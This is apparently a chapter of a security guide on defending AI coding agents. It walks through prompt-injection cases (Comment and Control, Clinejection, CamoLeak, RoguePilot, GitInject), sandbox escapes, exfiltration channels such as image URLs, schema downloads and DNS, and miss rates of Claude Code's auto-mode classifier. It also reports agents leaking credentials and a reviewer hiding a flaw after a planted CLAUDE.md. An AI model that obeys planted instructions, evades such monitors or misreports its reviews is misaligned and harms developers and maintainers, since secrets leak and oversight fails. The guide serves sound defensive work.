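People are more critical when they are asked to approve something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up far less often than permission prompts and are easier to compare with what the developer wanted. This suggests that a team should reserve permission prompts for a few consequential actions.

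Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) recommends that tools ask for confirmation before contacting new network destinations, pushing, merging, publishing or writing outside the project folder. The confirmation prompt should show the actual address and data, because a developer can't judge a command whose variables haven't been filled in. If nobody is there to answer, the harness should refuse the action.

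### Saved approvals and allowlists

Developers who tire of permission prompts turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a terminal command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some terminal commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

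Saved approvals can also leak secrets. If an approved command contains a password, the settings file that records the approval can contain it too, and anyone who commits that file publishes the password. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro investigated Claude Code's "don't ask again" approvals and found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials.

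Tools differ in what they let through without asking a person:

| Tool | What can run without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Read-only tools, edits inside the project folder, and other actions that a classifier allows |
| Codex | Commands on a list that it treats as safe |
| Cursor | Commands on an allowlist |
| Copilot's command-line version | Commands on a built-in read-only list, commands the user has set to run automatically, and every command in "yolo" mode |

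The Copilot row follows PromptArmor. These behaviours change between releases, so a team should check the version it has installed.

Allowlists fail because a command's name doesn't determine its effect. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), researched for Pillar Security, reports that Codex allowed a Git command because its name looked read-only, although some of its options had side effects. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0. A safe rule would have to account for the full command, the folder it runs in and the settings it loads, and few people can list all of those in advance.

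Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, says Cursor's documentation now calls its allowlist best-effort and warns that bypasses are possible. Docker also says Pillar wants the industry to drop allowlists and give agents full command access inside an isolated environment. Pillar's proposal goes further than necessary, because a short allowlist still spares the developer some pointless approval prompts. But the allowlist shouldn't be the only protection for the developer's account against planted text.

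Workspace trust is a developer's approval of a whole folder. Until the developer grants it, an agent may refuse to load the project's own settings, skills and hooks, according to Software Mansion, a software development company. This helps against a project that attacks as soon as someone opens it. It helps much less once the developer has trusted the folder, and it doesn't stop text in an ordinary source file from steering the agent.

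### When a classifier decides

Since August 2026 Claude Code's auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles a proposed action:

1. The harness allows tools that only read or search, along with commands covered by the user's narrower rules. It ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.
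2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review them later in the project's history.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including terminal commands and web requests. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about it at more length and decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a fooled agent's explanations can't affect its decisions. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

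Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier:

| What the classifier judged | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from ordinary work by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
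| Attacks written by Apollo Research, a UK safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier |

The 17% comes from the most realistic test for missed actions, which was also the smallest. It amounts to about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of those actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

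In the tester study, asking the testers about every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them.

Trajectory Labs' 720 failed injection attempts are weaker evidence for the classifier than they seem. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. In the same evaluation, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time in its Auto-review mode. The attacks were also optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested.

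An attacker who targets auto mode itself can succeed much more often. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, wunderwuzzi (2026) reports success rates of 60% to 80% in a small test of such an attack and concludes that agents still need isolation.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 requests about running and deploying software that didn't make clear what was permitted. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The test scenarios were deliberately borderline, so this figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's lower ones. But the test exposed a gap in the second step above, because many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

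### Copilot on autopilot

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Adversa AI reported in October 2026. Adversa's researchers put GitHub Copilot's command-line version in autopilot mode, which lets the agent continue without stopping to ask, and asked it to read a web page. The page contained hidden instructions, scrambled so that safety filters couldn't read them. Copilot unscrambled them and treated them as its own plan. The contents of a .env.prod file, where many projects keep production passwords, reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

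One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Users who leave model selection on "Auto" don't see which model they get. Heaton advises picking a model deliberately. That makes the agent's behaviour more predictable, but the defence still depends on the model recognising each attack.

GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. It told The Register, a technology news site, that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. The user did choose autopilot, and no vendor can vouch for every web page, but GitHub wrongly treats a request to read a page as permission to send a production file to a stranger. Developers also can't know in advance which pages are hostile. In practice, GitHub's position leaves users to limit what the agent can reach while it reads. A sandbox without the production file would have prevented this leak, as would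 a network rule that blocked unknown servers.

### Types of sandbox

An action is approved or rejected before it starts. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces a sandbox while the action runs, so the sandbox still works if the approval was a mistake.

An operating-system sandbox restricts one program and the programs it starts, without moving them to another machine. It starts quickly and can use the developer's existing tools, but it needs precise rules because the computer is full of other software. A container gives programs their own view of the files and network while sharing the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system with its own kernel, so an attacker who controls everything inside it still has to break through the software that hosts it. It also takes more memory and setup. The protection from a container or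 virtual machine depends largely on what the developer shares with it, and a virtual machine that can open the developer's whole home folder protects little of value.

A useful sandbox has to limit both file and network access. If the agent can't write outside the project but has unrestricted internet access, it can still send out everything it can read. If it has no internet access but can write anywhere, it can leave instructions for a program that has it. NVIDIA gives the example of a terminal's startup file, which runs the next time the developer opens one. An attacker could also change an address in the settings of Git or a download program, so that later requests go to the wrong server.

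Anthropic describes Claude Code's built-in sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because developers must configure each new capability and tasks that need access to the network or the host break the isolation. Developers may turn off a sandbox that is too much trouble, so one with a few well-chosen exceptions can protect a team better than a stricter one.

### When trusted programs act on the agent's files

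Many sandboxes let the agent write anywhere in the project folder, on the assumption that changes there can't affect the rest of the machine. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues published seven ways around the sandboxes and command rules of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent did not have to break out itself.

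Project folders contain many files that a code editor reads or runs. The editor may scan the project's Git settings, run a task that the project defines, or start the project's copy of Python to check its version. A sandboxed agent can write these files without breaking its rules, and an unsandboxed editor then acts on them with the developer's full access.

Other sandbox escapes had different causes. One of Antigravity's sandboxes allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox, so an agent could use it to do things the sandbox blocked, such as opening a restricted file.

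Cursor's developers patched the flaws reported in the editor, and OpenAI patched Codex. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, judging the flaws difficult to exploit because the user must fall for a trick or trust a repository containing planted instructions. But coding agents routinely open unfamiliar repositories. Pillar has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, but most of the vendors' responses confirm that the flaws were real.

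The practical solution is to run the helper programs inside the same boundary as the agent. If the editor's extensions, the Git tools and the test runner all run in one virtual machine, a malicious file that exploits one of them gives the attacker access only to what that machine contains. Where that isn't possible, the files that can start programs should be read-only for the agent. Protecting a list of file names is weaker. One of the Cursor flaws worked because Git's settings don't have to be in a folder called .git.

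### How data gets out

Blocking the terminal's web requests closes the most obvious route, but several others can carry a short secret such as a key.

| Channel | Where the data travels | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | In the address or the body of the request | Send all traffic through a proxy that refuses unlisted destinations |
| Images that load automatically | In the image addresses that the agent puts in its answer | Don't load remote images in the agent's output |
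| Schema downloads | In the address of a file-format description that the editor fetches | Turn off automatic downloads |
| Name lookups | In the name that the computer asks a DNS server to find | Answer lookups only for allowed names |
| Comments, commits and pushes | In text or project history that outsiders can read | Withhold write access, or have a person approve each one |

CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that security researcher Omer Mayraz discovered, let attackers use images to send out private data. An attacker could hide instructions in a pull request's description, where other users wouldn't see them. Copilot Chat had the permissions of whoever asked it a question, so it could read that person's private repositories. According to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, the data left without triggering ordinary network controls. The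 method worked better for short, valuable strings than for large files, and BlackFog's *CamoLeak* says Mayraz demonstrated it with AWS keys and the private description of an undisclosed vulnerability. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

In the RoguePilot attack, which Orca Security discovered, a developer opened a Codespace, GitHub's cloud development environment, from an issue that contained planted instructions. Those instructions could lead Copilot to a privileged GitHub token and make it write the token into the address of a schema, a file that describes how another file should be laid out. According to AlgeriaTech's *A New Class of Developer Tool Exploitation*, Codespaces downloaded schemas automatically by default, so Copilot only had to write a file and the editor's request for the schema sent the token out. The attack exploited the mistaken assumption that downloading a schema only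 brings information in.

Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before a connection exists, but they can leak a key even if a firewall then blocks the connection. To find a server's address, a computer sends the server's name to a DNS resolver, and the query eventually reaches whoever runs that domain. A name can be long enough to include a typical key. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, but a trusted resolver may still forward the query, so it should also refuse names that aren't on the allowlist. If a proxy handles all web traffic, the sandbox doesn't need to look up outside names at all, since the proxy can check each one first.

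Comments and commits are harder to block because publishing is part of a coding agent's work. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes how an attacker can collect stolen secrets from a public issue thread. In the Copilot case, GitHub filtered environment variables and used a secret scanner and a network firewall. The researcher still got a secret out, partly by encoding it so the scanner didn't recognise it.

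A Git push can expose much more than one secret because it can include the project's entire history. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 531 web domains serving the same file to coding agents. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* explains that the file was written as a backup skill and contained instructions for agents to push every branch to an unfamiliar server. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed them. A harness can block this by requiring approval before an agent adds a new Git destination.

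### Why an allowed domain can still leak

A domain allowlist controls which services receive requests, but attackers can have accounts on many of those services too. Suppose the climbing-gym developer allows traffic to GitHub so that the agent can read issues. An attacker could plant instructions for the agent to copy the .env file to a repository the attacker owns. The proxy would allow the upload because it checks only that the connection goes to GitHub. Narrowing the developer's token wouldn't help if the planted instructions included the attacker's access token.

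Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can see the domain but not the repository, the account or the type of request. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic and check the full request to distinguish reading one project's issues from writing to a stranger's repository. A credential broker that allows only one operation on one repository provides the same control with less work.

Trusted domains can also pass data to outsiders. CamoLeak used Camo, the GitHub service that fetches outside images for the site's users. The browser contacted only GitHub, but the pattern of image requests could still reveal information to an outsider. Before allowing a domain, a team should ask who else can receive or observe what the agent sends there. A package registry that allows only downloads is fairly safe, but a file-sharing site or cloud storage service is not, even if the developer's own files are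 there.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge case by case where data may go. Before a push or a pull request, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to outsiders. The classifier can catch a leak that a domain rule would miss, but it can also make mistakes. A network rule is better for blocking any destination the task never needs.

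### A configuration for the booking service

The developer of the booking service could use the following settings. They assume that the agent will sometimes follow planted instructions.

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run the agent, the editor's helper programs and the tests in one virtual machine containing only this project and a test database | Reading the payment key, cloud key, npm token or SSH key on the laptop; a helper program outside acting on a planted file |
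| Make the settings for the agent, the editor and Git read-only to the agent | An edit that turns off approval or leaves a command to run later |
| Share no background services, such as Docker's, with the virtual machine | Getting a more powerful program on the laptop to act for the agent |
| Refuse all outbound traffic except through a proxy, and let the proxy do the name lookups | Sending the .env file to an unknown server, or leaking a key in a lookup |
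| Let the proxy pass package downloads but no uploads | Publishing stolen data as a package |
| Provide GitHub access through a broker that can only read this repository | Posting comments, pushing code, or writing to an attacker's account |
| Turn off remote images and automatic schema downloads | Requests that a display or editor makes without the agent asking for them |
| Apply finished changes as a patch to a clean copy outside the virtual machine, after reading them | Publishing code that nobody has checked, or bringing the agent's Git settings back to the laptop |

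The broker holds the GitHub token, so the test database password is the only credential left inside. The agent's changes still reach the public repository, but only after the developer has read them. Even if all five untrusted inputs remain, the earlier count of inputs, credentials and channels is now 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 paths, down from 120, and all five pass through that review.

This setup is somewhat less convenient. The agent can't look up documentation on the open web, so the developer has to allow particular sites or do the research in a separate session that contains no project files. A package that downloads extra files from elsewhere during installation will fail until somebody adds an exception. Planted text can still lead the agent to do damage inside the virtual machine, for example by wiping the test database, so the developer should keep a copy of the database and leave the approval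 checks on.

### Giving a cloud agent its own identity

A cloud agent already runs on a separate machine, but that machine may have access to a company's private network. OpenAI's Codex Cloud can connect to one through Tailscale, whose software links machines securely. Heaton quotes Tailscale as saying, "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet", meaning the customer's private network. An agent asked to fix a test could then contact a payroll server.

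Tailscale advises giving the agent its own labelled identity, called a tag, so that it follows rules written for it instead of inheriting the access of whoever created its key. For the booking service, an administrator could create a tag for coding agents and write one rule that lets agents with that tag reach the test database. The agent couldn't reach the production server, even though the developer still could. According to Tailscale's *Group devices with tags*, tags are free on every plan, but only an owner or certain administrators can define one.

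The key that connects the agent to the network also needs protection. Tailscale reports that an AI agent used a stolen Tailscale key in a break-in at Hugging Face, and that workload identity federation and flow logs could have reduced the risk. With federation, the cloud platform confirms the machine's identity each time it connects, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Flow logs record which machines contacted each other, so a team can spot an agent connecting to a machine its task didn't require.

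Separate identities also make access easier to withdraw. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes an agent that a whole team can use. Revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere that identity was used. But the separate identity also lets people in a channel ask Claude to read a repository they can't open themselves, if the channel's profile allows it. Anyone who can add people to the channel can therefore give them access to the repository through Claude, so the channel's permissions should cover only what every member may see.

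## Running a coding agent in a build pipeline

A coding agent is most exposed in a build pipeline, where a stranger can start it and the runner may hold the keys for publishing the software. Many projects run agents this way. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 GitHub workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's action for Gemini CLI.

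### Events, jobs and the pipeline token

In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a maintainer defines a workflow in a file that lists the events that trigger it, such as a new issue, a comment, a pull request or a scheduled time. The workflow runs one or more jobs, each on its own runner. Each job is a list of steps, and each step either runs a command or calls an action, a reusable component such as the Claude Code Action.

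A job can have two kinds of credentials. GitHub gives it a temporary token, GITHUB_TOKEN, and the workflow file can limit the token's permissions, for example to reading code or writing comments. The workflow can also give the job stored secrets, such as the API key used to call the model or the token used to publish a package.

The event that triggers a workflow largely determines what a stranger's text can reach. When an outsider proposes a change from a fork, a workflow triggered by the ordinary pull_request event doesn't receive the repository's secrets. One triggered by the pull_request_target variant does. A team that wants an agent to review outside contributions automatically would naturally choose this variant, because the agent needs its model key. Workflows triggered by a new issue also receive secrets, and the person filing the issue doesn't have to get any code accepted.

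A pipeline that keeps strangers' code away from its secrets can still leak them if an agent turns a stranger's text into commands. The security company Aikido documented such cases in December 2025 under the name PromptPwnd. In these cases, text from issues, pull requests and commits reached agents that could run commands or edit the repository, which allowed secrets to leak (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*).

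### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that runs entirely inside GitHub. The attacker writes a comment or a title, a coding agent acts on it, and the stolen credentials come back in another comment or a commit. Guan called it Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that direct malware. The post, which appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), covers agents from three vendors.

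Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review copied the title of a pull request into its prompt. It set no limits on Claude's tools, and the commands Claude ran inherited the job's credentials. A malicious title led Claude to collect those credentials and report them as a security finding, which the workflow posted in public. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, where few maintainers would look. Google's Gemini CLI Action similarly copied issues and comments into its prompt, and Gemini posted its own API key in a public comment.

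GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection, including the secret scanner and network firewall described earlier. Its filter removed secrets from the terminal the agent used but left them in the program that had started the terminal, and the agent could inspect that program. Copilot also started only when a maintainer assigned an issue to it, but the instructions were in a hidden comment that GitHub doesn't normally display, so the maintainer approved a harmless-looking request without seeing them.

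All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid bounties: $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection. It blocked one command that the attack had used. Google added warnings to the system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation.

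Guan objects that these fixes leave each agent with the same tools and secrets. That seems right for Anthropic's fix, since other commands can reveal the same data. But only some repositories with an agent are exposed, because the pull-request version of the attack needs a workflow that has access to secrets when it runs on outsiders' pull requests.

Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that no vendor issued a CVE number or a public advisory. A team that relies on vulnerability alerts would therefore have received none. Because such cases can go unrecorded, the low count of injection incidents in public databases is slightly weaker evidence that they are rare.

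### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own pipelines

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories with the agents in their default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that in each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component used it with more power than the earlier check had allowed for. Meged presented the full results at the Black Hat conference in August.

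Meged found three flaws in the Claude Code Action. The first was in the command checker, which applied 23 tests but treated one Git option as harmless text, although Git would use it as the location of a program to run. After Anthropic fixed this by removing terminal access, Meged got secrets out through commands that read data without needing approval. After Anthropic patched that flaw too, Meged got secrets out through the public download counters on Hugging Face.

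The last of these is CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code's web-fetching tool pre-approved all of huggingface.co, although anyone can host files there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, so an agent could signal data to an attacker by fetching the attacker's files. The approval applied even if a workflow had its own list of permitted tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163, and rates the severity 6.0 (medium). That score covers one way of getting data out rather than the whole attack chain, which began with running code on Anthropic's runner.

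Google's flaw, CVE-2026-12537, involved workspace trust. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, according to the advisory text in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. On a laptop, a person had to grant that trust. In a pipeline, a planted settings file could run code on the host before the sandbox started, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 10.0 on version 4 of the standard scale and 7.8 on version 3.

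Google's advisory also covers a mode that approves every action, in which Gemini CLI had ignored the user's tool allowlist. Version 0.39.1 enforces the list and requires explicit trust, and the matching version of the pipeline action is 0.1.22. Google warned that some workflows relying on the old behaviour "may fail silently" until their owners change the list, The Hacker News (2026) reports.

OpenAI's pipeline ran Codex twice in the same folder. During the first run, planted text could make the agent write an AGENTS.md file, which the more privileged second run loaded as trusted guidance. OpenAI split the work into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Witts says the vendors have patched all the flaws, but part of OpenAI's fix was to its own workflow, so a company that built a similar two-run pipeline has to separate the runs itself. Underhill (2026) also notes this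 risk in *Black Hat 2026*.

### Clinejection

Guan's and Meged's attacks were demonstrations. A similar weakness in Cline, an open-source coding agent, ended with an unauthorised package on thousands of machines.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. They let any GitHub user trigger it and gave Claude access to a terminal. The security researcher Adnan Khan found, as he describes in *Clinejection*, that the workflow inserted each issue's title into the prompt. In a copy of the repository, he used a planted title to get Claude to install a package that ran his code.

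The maintainers had restricted the sorting job's pipeline token so that it could read code and write to issues but could not change code or publish anything. The restriction failed because any job on the main branch, whatever its token allowed, could write to the cache, which stores downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. Cline's nightly release job, which held publishing credentials, loaded packages from the same cache, so an intruder in the sorting job could leave altered packages for the release job to run.

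Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions were no less powerful than those for normal releases. The two editor marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher, and npm tied them to the package, which was the same for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the maintainers removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. They deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one.

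On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for an installation script that installed OpenClaw, the assistant agent mentioned earlier. The package stayed up for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a pipeline security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

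The harm was small because OpenClaw is not malware, and Endor Labs, another security company, rated the impact as low. But the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware that stole every user's keys.

It took longer to establish how the attacker got the token. Before publishing anything, Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January, but could not tell whether the intruder had come in through an issue. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's publicly visible test and reused it against the sorting workflow. Because Cline did not respond, the flaw stayed open while at least one other person knew about it.

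### How common the flaw is

Wang and colleagues call this type of flaw agentic workflow injection and divide it into two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, a stranger's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent acts on it. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences a model's answer, and a later script uses that answer as if a maintainer had written it. A workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository had both flaws. One job gave Codex the title and body of each new issue and asked for suitable labels, and the next job applied whatever labels Codex returned.

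The researchers built TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them. It traces text that outsiders control through prompts, answers, variables and scripts, then checks whether a rule stops outsiders from starting the job. Of 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, 881 had a dangerous path. An effective rule protected 362 of them, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable, including 343 that nobody had reported before. Of the confirmed cases, 419 had prompt-to-script injection and 103 had prompt-to-agent injection, including 26 that had both.

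The confirmed cases make up 3.7% of the workflows, but they are spread very unevenly across actions. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text, accounts for 393 of them, about half of the 795 workflows in the study that used it. The Claude Code Action accounts for 13 out of 5,212, or roughly 0.25%. By default, only people with write access can start the Claude Code Action, though a workflow's author can open it to others, as Cline did. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions examined had any control over who could start them. Safe defaults appear to matter a great deal, since only 56 of the 881 workflows with a dangerous path had an effective rule written by their own authors.

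Here, "exploitable" means the researchers judged that a stranger's text could reach a sensitive operation, assuming the text could control the model's answer. A given model might refuse to follow it. The consequences also vary, from a wrong label on an issue to commands run on the runner. But TaintAWI also missed some flaws. In a sample of 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised, the researchers found 13 real ones.

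Wang and colleagues advise workflow authors to pass the agent an issue's number instead of its text, and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads them in the tool result. It is a weak defence on its own, because agents readily followed error messages in Fu and colleagues' tests.

### GitInject

GitInject tests whether the agents follow the hostile instructions they are given. For each run, Isbarov and colleagues' program creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, plants the hostile text and triggers the workflow. It then checks through GitHub whether a token leaked or the repository changed, and deletes everything. When the outcome was a bad review, a model judged it and the researchers checked the model's verdict. They tried eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows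 for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Every vendor's workflow was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

The attacks' success depended heavily on where the malicious instructions were placed. When they were in the text of a pull request or issue, six of the nine models compared resisted every attack. When an outsider's pull request added an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, both attacks succeeded against seven of the nine. The workflow had downloaded the proposed change, and the harness loaded the outsider's file as the project's own guidance before the review began. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, so the choice of model also mattered. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a Claude-based reviewer similarly refused in a real attack in February, when an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw tried to use a poisoned configuration file against it.

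One attack needed no tools. A pull request added a security check with a deliberate flaw and a CLAUDE.md file saying that a separate team reviewed such code. Claude did not flag the flaw in its review, though it had caught it when the file was absent.

The researchers also measured what each countermeasure cost, using nine of the attacks and five ordinary review tasks:

| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks that still worked | Attacks that still worked |
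|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't store the pipeline token in the downloaded repository | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, from the download | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| All three, and run only for trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Keeping the token out of the download had no downside in these tests and takes one line in the workflow file, so every project should do it. The zero in the last row covers only attacks by outsiders, the only kind in the set. Each attack was run only five times, so one that failed every time could still succeed in up to 43% of attempts. The researchers had also switched Gemini's workflow to the event that supplies secrets, so the theft of its API key doesn't show what would happen under Google's original setting.

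### A safer workflow for sorting issues

The developer of the climbing-gym booking service wants a model to label new issues. The following workflow allows this without giving a stranger's text a route to anything valuable:

1. An outsider files an issue. Nothing runs until the developer adds a "triage" label.
2. A reading job starts on a clean runner, with a pipeline token that has no permissions. A short script takes the issue's text from the event and sends it to a model that has no tools. The job doesn't download the repository or use a cache.
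3. The job passes one word to the next job: "bug", "question", "request" or "unclear".
4. A labelling job starts on a different runner. It contains no model, and its token can only edit issues. Ordinary code checks that the word is one of the four, then labels the issue whose number came from the event. If the check fails, the issue waits for the developer.
5. Releases run in a separate workflow after the developer has read the changes and approved them. That workflow downloads its packages afresh, and npm accepts new versions from nowhere else.

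Each step has a cost. Restricting the reading job is the only one that would have stopped all three sets of attacks by itself:

| Step | Cost | Comment and Control | Novee's attacks | Clinejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can start the job | Outsiders wait for a maintainer | Might stop Claude and Gemini; Copilot already required this | Only if the maintainer spots the planted text | Probably, since the title was visible |
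| Give the reading job no secrets, tools or write access | The model can't run tests, open code or reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, because Claude could not have run code or altered the cache |
| Send only a fixed-format result to a separate job | No written summaries | Closes the public comment, but not the log | Stops the Codex attack | No, because the cache connected the jobs |
| Validate the result | Odd answers need a person | Rejects a stolen key sent as an answer | No | No |
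| Review releases and accept them from one workflow only | Nightly versions wait, and builds take longer | No | Not the theft, but possibly a malicious release afterwards | Yes, if npm also refuses old tokens |

Attackers can sometimes get around a restricted trigger. RyotaK showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that a flaw in Anthropic's action undermined its permission check. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, an attacker could bypass the check by registering a bot account, and Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days. The developer should also read an issue's raw text before adding the label, because the normal view can hide instructions.

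Most of the work happens in the reading job, but its script needs one secret, the key for the model, unless a broker holds it. Without a broker, the developer should use a key that has a low spending limit and only works for calling the model. The model in this job has no tool that can read the key. A broker is more important when a job's agent can open files, because the agent may be able to read the key. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's action removed secrets from the environment of terminal commands but did not apply the same protection to its file-reading tool.

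Cline already required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but whoever held the stolen token could skip that approval and publish directly. Cline has since moved to trusted publishing, in which npm checks the identity of the workflow for each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), advises maintainers to turn off publishing through traditional tokens as well. Trusted publishing would not help if the approved workflow itself loaded a poisoned cache, because the malicious version would carry the right identity. This is why the release job downloads its packages afresh, which adds a few minutes to each build.

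The design fits code review less well, because a reviewer has to open the proposed code. The workflow can at least take instruction files and settings from the main branch instead of the contribution. Anthropic made a similar change in version 1.0.74 of its action, which restores the .claude folder and the MCP server list from the target branch, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751*. But any fixed format for a review has to allow "approve" as an answer, and no script can tell whether planted text produced it. The agent's approval should therefore never count as the review required for a release.

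## Vetting extensions, MCP servers, skills and project settings

Attackers can put malicious code in an add-on for a coding agent, as they can in an ordinary software library, but they can also use the add-on to give the model harmful instructions. A skill may contain no code, in which case a scanner built to find malicious code won't detect the attack. Red Hat (2026), a business software company, calls the skill file the one part of a Claude Code plug-in with no automated defence.

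A plugin is a bundle that can hold several kinds of add-on at once, and each kind can do harm in its own way:

| Add-on | How it can run code | How it can instruct the model | What can change it after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor extension | Runs inside the editor, under the developer's account | Can start an agent with a prompt of its own | The next automatic update |
| MCP server on the laptop | Runs as a program under the developer's account | Tool descriptions and results | The next update of its package |
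| Remote MCP server | Only through commands that the agent runs | Tool descriptions and results | Its owner, at any time |
| Skill | Through its scripts, or commands that the agent runs | All of its text | Whoever controls its repository |
| Hook | Runs a command at a set event, without the model | Some hooks add their output to the context | Anyone who can edit the script it calls |
| Project settings | By defining hooks and MCP servers | By switching on other add-ons | Any accepted change to the project |

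### Instructions in MCP tool descriptions

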